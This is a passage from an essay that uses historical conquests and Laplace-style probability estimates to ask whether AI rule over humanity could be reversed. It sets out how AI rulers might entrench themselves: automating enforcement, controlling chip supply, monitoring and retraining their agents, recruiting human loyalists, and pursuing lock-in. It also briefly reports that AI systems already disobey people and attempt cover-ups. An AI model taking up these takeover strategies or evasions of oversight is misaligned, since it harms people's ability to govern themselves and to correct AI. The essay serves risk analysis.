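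Historians have often called this mutiny a point of no return for British rule. Meyer doubts it was that decisive and finds that most of the sailors cared more about their working conditions than about independence. Wavell, the viceroy, thought the navy was basically sound and played golf during the crisis. The British government announced on the second day of the mutiny that it would send ministers to negotiate India's future, too soon for the mutiny to have prompted the decision.

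The mutiny probably mattered more as one sign of a wider and quieter defection. Johnson's *Transitions* quotes a secret paper from that September in which Wavell warned that the police and junior officials knew British control would soon end and were looking to "new masters" for their careers. The army was more reliable, but its British officers were leaving. A provincial governor could not overrule Indian ministers who threatened to resign, because he had nobody to replace them with. In December the Cabinet concluded that neither the army nor the administration could impose a period of firm British rule. Johnson adds that Britain had new priorities at home, so the defection was only part of the reason for leaving.

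The two cases differ mainly in what the intermediaries expected. In 1857 many of them thought the British might win, or preferred them to the likely alternative. In 1946 almost everyone expected the British to leave, so an ambitious policeman had little reason to take risks for them. Such expectations are partly self-fulfilling, because a ruler becomes weaker as more of its staff prepare for the next ruler.

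### Mamluk Egypt: rulers bought from abroad

The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt from 1250 to 1517, did not need Egyptians as soldiers. Merchants bought boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and later from the Caucasus, and sold them to the sultan and his commanders. The boys converted to Islam, trained for years as cavalrymen and gained their freedom when they joined the army. Their sons grew up as free Muslims and mostly could not join the elite corps, so the ruling class had to buy most of each new generation. Some sultans did pass the throne to their sons.

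This system survived the Black Death, which reached Egypt in 1347 and killed perhaps a third or more of its people, including many of the Mamluks. The surviving Mamluks bought more recruits and stayed in power. They lost it only when the Ottomans invaded, with some help from inside. At the decisive battle in Syria in 1516, the Mamluk governor of Aleppo deserted with his troops, and the Ottomans later made him governor of Egypt.

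The Mamluks depended on Egyptians for food and on local clerks to run the tax offices, but this never let Egyptians take power. A farmer who stopped working would soon go hungry, and the soldiers who came to force him had no relatives in his village. This suggests that people have more leverage when rulers need them as soldiers than when rulers need them as farmers. If so, people could lose most of their leverage when AI takes over enforcement, even if AI rulers still need them to lay cables and mine copper.

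A ruling group that recruits from outside still depends on others for its recruits. The Mamluks, for example, relied on a slave trade that crossed other states' territory. AI rulers would similarly rely on a supply of chips, but if they controlled the chip factories, they would not depend on foreign merchants.

Egypt's earlier sultans bought the Mamluks partly because foreigners with no local ties seemed more loyal than local troops, but the Mamluks overthrew the dynasty that had bought them and took power for the first time. A government that replaced its police with AI systems because the systems would never side with protesters would be taking a similar risk.

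### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this concern from armies to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, which gives people influence even where they have no vote. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people's work and thought.

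Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments depend on their citizens in three main ways. Governments need taxes, so they have a reason to educate people and help businesses grow. They need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or let a government fall. They also need people to write, interpret and enforce the law, and those people can use their own judgement. If AI did all this work, a government could neglect or mistreat its citizens with little harm to itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens.

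People could lose influence even if no AI system sought power. A company that kept people involved in every decision might lose business to one that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Attempts to protect people could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on the government's payments, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

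If this argument is right, AI rulers could come to power without a conquest, and people would have lost most of the usual means of reversing AI rule before they knew they needed them. But the argument has several weaknesses.

Rulers can need people and still treat them badly. Britain needed Indian farmers and soldiers throughout its rule, yet a famine in Bengal killed up to three million people in 1943. Spain needed Andean miners and worked many of them to death. Dependence gave these people some way to pressure their rulers, but the pressure could take generations to work.

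Institutions also support many people they don't need. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. The broader evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing reliance on oil and minerals to have this effect. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its police and army, and neither oil states nor pensions show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

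One voter acting alone has almost no influence, but millions of voters can remove a government together, and they would lose something important if they no longer could. This answers another objection, that it would matter little to most individuals whether bankers and officials were people or machines, because they have almost no influence already.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI treat them as passive. These scenarios include only feedback loops that make the problem worse, but real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opposition to AI includes strikes by writers and attempts to corrupt training data. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may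 be better able to organise. AI will also spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, so people are less likely to lose power uniformly across the world.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect AI. For example, fear of losing control might lead voters to demand strict limits years before AI could take control. This would be an escape from gradual disempowerment, because people would act while governments and companies still needed them.

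These objections make a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. Uneven adoption helps only if countries that adopt AI slowly can still defend themselves against faster adopters. So the dispute is largely about timing and whether people would resist strongly enough while AI still needed them.

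### What does AI still need people for?

As of late 2026, AI needs people for nearly all the physical work that keeps it running. Workers could stop doing most of it, but some stoppages would affect AI much sooner than others.

| What AI needs | What people do | When a stoppage would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power stations and repair lines | Hours to days |
| Enforcement | Serve as police, guards and soldiers | Days to weeks |
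| Repair | Replace failed chips, pumps and cables | Months to years |
| Construction | Build data centres and power lines | Growth slows, but existing machines keep running |
| Chips | Build, supply and maintain chip factories | Growth slows, and old chips wear out over years |

Electricity gives people the fastest leverage, because many data centres keep only a day or two of fuel for their backup generators. About 76 million people worked in the energy industry in 2024, and the number was rising. Making chips takes fewer people, but chips are very hard to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips and employs more than 80,000 people. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

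Refusing to do repairs would take longer to have an effect. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run on 16,384 chips that stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of these stops. If each of those faults had ruined a chip, about 8% of the chips would have failed in a year, and half would still have worked after eight years. Cooling systems would probably break sooner. Software restarted the run nearly every time without much human help, but people still had to replace broken parts.

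The need for human thought will probably shrink faster than the need for human physical work, because developers can copy a new AI model to many data centres at once, whereas each robot has to be built separately. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, only 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate it would take more than sixty years to reach a billion. But AI that speeds up research might also speed up robotics, so growth may not stay this slow. If robots could build more robots and their number doubled every year, reaching a billion would take about eight years. The number of robots is only a rough guide to how much human work they could replace, because most of today's robots do one task in a fixed place.

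AI may replace people in enforcement sooner than in construction. Drones have caused a large share of recent casualties in Ukraine, and they need far fewer soldiers at the front than infantry do. People still build and launch them, but guiding them is largely a software problem. If the Mamluk case is a good guide, automating enforcement could reduce people's leverage more than automating farms or building sites would.

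### Leverage before the need ends

People's leverage might not shrink in proportion to their share of the work. Suppose AI could do 99% of the work of running a power grid but could not repair large transformers. The few thousand people who repaired them could still cut off the electricity. They would lose this leverage once machines could do the repairs too, so people could stay powerful until quite late and then lose their power suddenly.

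However, if only a few people's work were still essential, they would be easier to control. An AI ruler could not bribe or guard 76 million energy workers, but it might manage with 5,000 transformer engineers. It could also train substitutes or stockpile spare parts. As in 1857, it would not need everyone's cooperation if it could find enough people who preferred its rule to the alternative.

Jedlička expects that some people would side with AI rulers. Employees of AI companies, and others whose income depended on AI, might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" opposed to people who had lost their work or independence. In Robinson's terms, the loyalists would be AI's local intermediaries. AI rulers would need them most in the early years, to keep the power stations and police forces running.

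Officials' expectations would probably help AI rulers stay in power. Indian officials abandoned Britain because they expected it to leave. Human officials who expected AI to grow stronger every year would instead have reason to prove their loyalty early. To win them over, a resistance movement would have to show that AI rule might end.

The best time for people to act would be before AI rulers could supply power, make repairs and enforce their rule without them. But until then, AI rulers would have strong reason to treat people well and avoid a confrontation, so people would have to use their leverage before they had much to complain about. Māori faced a similar problem in 1840, when there were few settlers in New Zealand and most of the harm was still to come.

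### Could AI agents desert AI rulers?

AI rulers that no longer needed people would still need other AI systems. If one system or a small group held power, it would rely on many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to run factories, courts and drones. These agents would be its intermediaries, and they might also defect.

AI systems already disobey people at times, as in the attacks on computer systems and the attempted cover-ups that Lindsey mentions, so AI rulers might also have trouble controlling their agents. But an agent that disobeys people would not necessarily disobey AI rulers to help people. AI rulers might be better than today's developers at detecting disobedience, since they could monitor their agents with more capable systems, and they could retrain any that disobeyed.

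If an AI ruler's agents could message each other freely, desertion might spread among them faster than a mutiny could spread between barracks. But deserters might be shut down, which could deter the others, and agents could also copy each other's obedience.

Copies of one AI system would be more likely than human soldiers to all obey or all refuse. Suppose each of 1,000 human soldiers independently has a 1% chance of refusing an order to shoot. At least one will almost certainly refuse, and others may follow. If the soldiers are instead identical copies of one AI system in identical situations, there is a 99% chance that none refuses and a 1% chance that they all do. Real agents would have different experiences, so they would fall somewhere between these two cases. An AI ruler could reduce the risk of mass refusal by testing the system thoroughly before copying it, or by using several different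 systems so that they would not all refuse at once.

Even a successful desertion would help people only if the deserters wanted people to govern themselves. Mamluk commanders repeatedly overthrew their sultans, who reigned for only about five or six years on average. Each time, another Mamluk or a Mamluk's son took the throne, and Egyptians remained under the same ruling class.

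## How much weight can the historical record bear?

Almost every conquest in the sample of eighteen eventually ended, which might suggest that AI rule would end too. Laplace's rule of succession gives a way to estimate the probability. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If we knew of 20 dominations and all 20 had ended, the chance that the next one ends would be 21 in 22, or about 95%.

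### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that every domination has the same unknown chance of ending, and that before we look at any cases, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance that 20 dominations all end is 1/21, and the chance that 21 all end is 1/22. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 21/22, the chance that the 21st domination ends if the first 20 did.

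*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902, the English translation of an 1814 work) applies the rule to the sunrise. After five thousand years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace adds that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why the sun rises. He also notes in the same chapter that if we change the coin at each throw, past throws give no information about the next one. AI rule might be a different coin, since it resembles past dominations in the relevant way only if the things that ended them could end it too.

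The answer also depends on whether we count all the conquests that ended or only those that were reversed. Of the 18 conquests in the table, 17 ended, so the rule gives a 90% chance that the next one will end. But only 8 ended with the conquered people back in power, so the rule gives a 45% chance that the next one will be reversed.

People who say that no empire lasts forever usually mean something stronger, that every domination ends. Laplace's assumptions give this law a probability of zero, however many cases fit it. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses the biologist Haldane's alternative, which gives such a law some probability from the start. If that prior probability is one half, 20 endings out of 20 raise it to 21/22. The same 20 cases can therefore make the law very likely or leave its probability at zero, depending on our prior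 assumptions.

The rule also leaves out what we already know. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that it would have put the chance of nuclear war in 1950 at 50%, because that was the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons. The post recommends basing the starting chance on similar cases instead. For AI rule, though, people mostly disagree about which cases are similar. The eighteen conquests give a 45% chance of reversal. Australia, New Zealand and the United States, where settlers displaced the people they conquered, give no reversals in three cases, for which the rule's estimate is 20%. Human rule over other animals would suggest a figure near zero. Choosing between these groups means deciding whether AI rulers would be near-peers who need the people they rule, a question we wanted the record to help answer.

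It is also unclear what counts as one trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the rule gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. If each year is a trial, it gives 52%. The paper recommends a formula that avoids this choice. After *S* events in *T* years, the chance of no event in the next *t* years is (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S*+1). The eighteen conquests lasted 4,211 years in total, and seventeen of them ended, so the formula gives a new domination a 34% chance of ending within a century and a 98% chance within a thousand years.

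### Striking out causes that AI rulers might not face

Suppose an AI ruler governs the whole world, uses no human staff or labour, and answers to no human public. We can make the historical sample more relevant to this ruler by removing the cases of rule that ended in ways its own could not.

An AI ruler with no rivals would be safe from the causes of 11 of the 17 endings. In seven of these, another state took over. In the other four, the rebels could hardly have succeeded without the actions of an outside power: France invaded Spain before Mexico's revolt, armies from neighbouring ex-colonies freed Peru, Japan drove the Dutch out of Indonesia, and China armed the Viet Minh. The 11 include all nine endings that were not reversals.

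Four of the remaining six needed human agents or labour. Soldiers deserted the Qing dynasty, Indian officials and police stopped expecting Britain to stay, and Portuguese officers overthrew their own government. In 1351 the Mongol Yuan dynasty conscripted about 150,000 Chinese labourers to work on the Yellow River, which set off a revolt. Rebels then cut off much of the southern grain that fed the Yuan capital.

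That leaves Algeria and the Congo. French voters grew tired of the Algerian war, and Belgian ministers doubted that their own public would support a similar one. An AI ruler with no home public would not face this pressure, so none of the cases remains as evidence that AI rule would be reversed.

| Endings struck out | Endings left | Chance of an ending within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
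| None | 17 | 34% | 98% |
| Those that needed an outside power | 6 | 15% | 77% |
| Also those that needed human agents or labour | 2 | 7% | 47% |
| Also those that needed a home public | 0 | 2% | 19% |

The percentages come from Sevilla and Erdil's formula, with *T* fixed at 4,211 years. When we strike out an ending, we don't assume the rulers would otherwise have stayed forever. If the Ottomans had never invaded Egypt, an Egyptian revolt might have overthrown the Mamluks in 1600. We know only that no such revolt succeeded in the 267 years they ruled, so we keep those years in the calculation and leave out the ending.

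The estimate depends heavily on how a single case is judged. Mongol commanders spent much of the 1360s fighting each other, which made it much easier for the founder of the Ming dynasty to march north and take the capital. If their quarrels mattered most, the Yuan should stay in the count, because AI rulers might quarrel too. The number of endings left in the count then rises from zero to one, and the estimated chance of an ending within 1,000 years rises from 19% to 35%.

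The type of AI ruler matters more. One that still needed human workers and officials, but had no rivals or home public, would be exposed to four of the 17 causes and would have a 66% chance of losing power within 1,000 years.

We can't judge from about four thousand years of evidence whether a ruler could last for a million, and the formula is almost no help over periods that long. Even with every ending removed from the record, it gives a 99.6% chance that the domination ends within a million years. That figure comes almost entirely from the formula's starting assumption, which treats one ending as already seen. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when we have other reasons to expect a long wait.

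### Shared causes and missing cases

The calculations so far treat the endings as independent. But six of the eight reversals came between 1947 and 1975, after a world war had weakened the European empires and while each new independent state made the next more likely. If we count those six as one event, the two colonies Spain lost after Napoleon's invasion as another, and the two places the Dutch took from Portugal as a third, the sample shrinks from eighteen cases to eleven. Only three of the eleven are reversals, so Laplace's rule gives a 31% chance of reversal instead of 45%. Grouping the cases this way probably goes too far, since Algerians had to fight for eight years for the independence that Nigerians got peacefully. Still, the eighteen cases contain less information than eighteen independent cases would.

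Lists of fallen empires also leave out most conquests that collapsed at once and some that succeeded completely. Arab armies conquered Egypt in the 640s, and over the following centuries most Egyptians adopted their rulers' language and religion. Nobody dates the end of that conquest, because the conquered gradually stopped being a separate people. The Norman conquest of England wasn't reversed in the usual sense either. It ended in a similar way, except that the rulers' descendants adopted the language of the ruled.

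A subtler bias comes from who can look at the record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a problem that Shulman and Bostrom studied in 2012. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is, on its own, weak evidence that it isn't very hard to produce, because any observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion.

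Permanent rule raises a similar problem. If a ruler had taken over the whole world centuries ago and kept it, people might not be free to study whether such rule can end. Our freedom to study the question is therefore weak evidence that permanent world rule is unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the bias does not ruin the argument from evolution, partly because intelligence-related traits also evolved separately in octopuses and crows, and humans could have existed to study the question even if they had not. Regional conquests are useful in the same way, because permanent rule over one island would not have stopped people elsewhere from writing about it. The sample includes Japan's rule of the Ryukyus, which continues today.

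No ruler has yet governed the whole world, so there is no close precedent for a single AI world government. With no cases to count, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that it would end, which just means we don't know. Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons have a similar problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2021 warning by Zaidi and Dafoe about drawing lessons from a single case and about biases in the historical record. It still finds that comparisons can be useful without supplying a policy to copy. For example, researchers have adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Jedlička likewise uses historical analogies mainly to identify recurring social processes, without assuming that AI will repeat any one precedent.

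This also seems the right way to use the conquests, because they are better evidence about how rulers lose power than about how often an AI ruler would lose it.

### Would there be enough time?

Even if we could reliably predict that AI rule would end within a few centuries, people might still be unable to end it when they wanted to. French rule in Algeria eventually ended, but for more than a century the people living under it effectively could not reverse it.

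A long delay would be especially dangerous if the rulers could use it to make themselves safer. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is fairly sure of staying in power for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure another forty. Suppose it has a 5% chance of losing power in each of these periods. After 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, it would still have a 42% chance of being in power. If the same 5% risk applied to every ten years instead, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be 0.6%. Permanence therefore depends mostly on whether the yearly risk keeps falling, and a ruler with a fairly weak hold on power at first could still become permanent.

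Strang found that colonies became independent at about the same rate whatever their age, which suggests that colonial rulers did not escape their dependence on other people over time. They could build forts and train officials, but they could not invent a replacement for the people they depended on. AI rulers might be able to, so the historical record is weakest as evidence where they would differ most from earlier rulers.

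Historical timescales are hard to apply to AI rule. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could think much faster than people, which would speed up the technological and social changes that cause wars and shifts in power. If AI societies changed 100 times as fast as human ones, the median conquest's 268 years would correspond to less than three years. Rivalries among AI systems might then bring down an AI ruler before most people had adapted to its rule.

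The same speed would make causes that depend on people slower by comparison. Indian noncooperation took 27 years to contribute to independence. In that time, rulers who could do 100 years of thinking in each calendar year could spend 2,700 years of thinking on a response, though they would still have to build factories and run physical experiments in ordinary time. So faster AI would probably make AI rule end sooner if AI systems caused the end, but make people less likely to end it themselves.

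### Causes nobody listed

In January 1989 East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained. It opened that November, after a party official mistakenly told reporters that new travel rules took effect at once. Crowds went to the checkpoints, and guards with no clear orders let them through. President Jimmy Carter called Iran "an island of stability" on New Year's Eve 1977, and the shah fled just over a year later. In 1970 hardly anyone would have guessed that a decree about the seniority of conscript officers would help end Portugal's empire.

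Rulers who looked secure have repeatedly fallen for reasons few people foresaw. This is the best argument for giving the record some weight even after the striking-out exercise, which removes only the causes we have thought of. An observer who did the same exercise for East Germany in January 1989 might have concluded that its government was safe. *AGI and Lock-in* does not present its list of past causes of instability as complete, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they have no argument that identifies and rules out every way an AI's goals could drift.

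Statisticians have tried to estimate the chance of an outcome that nobody has listed. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) examines a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. The rule puts the chance that the next observation is of an entirely new kind at 1/(*N* + *t* + 1), where *t* is the number of kinds known at the start and *N* is the number of observations made since. Suppose someone in 1200 could think of three ways for a domination to end: invasion, revolt and quarrels among the rulers. After the 17 endings in the sample, the chance that the next ending has a new kind of cause would be 1/21, or about 5%.

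But this depends on how finely we sort the causes. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, while breaking German codes, developed another method that estimates the chance of seeing something new from the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. If we classify the 17 endings more finely, six have a cause that no other ending shares, such as the coup in Lisbon that led to Angola's independence, which gives a 35% chance that the next ending would have a new cause. Both figures apply only if there is another ending, so neither measures how likely AI rule is to end at all.

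The pessimist can reply that even an unforeseen cause has to act through some weakness in the ruler's position. Honecker's government fell because crowds gathered and guards did not shoot. The shah lost power partly because oil workers went on strike and soldiers stopped obeying. Portugal's decree mattered because the officers it offended commanded troops. No list of triggers would ever be complete, but they seem to work through a much smaller set of weaknesses: people the ruler needs, rivals it can't control, and its own mistakes. An AI ruler that needed no people and had no rivals would still make mistakes.

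Forethought expects advanced AI to make fewer unforced errors and to predict events better than past rulers could. Copies of a system could also check each other's work. If each of five copies independently has a 1% chance of making the wrong decision, the chance that a majority gets it wrong is about 1 in 100,000. But if a shared flaw causes the errors, all five copies make the same mistake and the chance stays at 1%. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that error correction guards against random faults in storage and computing, but not against an AI's goals changing unexpectedly as it correctly processes new information. Its main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need is cybersecurity, because centralised power might let one hack cause problems worldwide.

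For AI rulers of about human ability, serious mistakes therefore seem likely at some point, but people are much less certain to benefit from them. The announcement in Berlin opened the border because thousands of people were ready to walk through it, and East Germans could soon vote in a free election. If a shared flaw shut down an AI government for a week, people would need to be organised enough to take over in that time and capable of running power stations and hospitals afterwards. Otherwise the rulers could restart from a backup, or another AI system could take their place.
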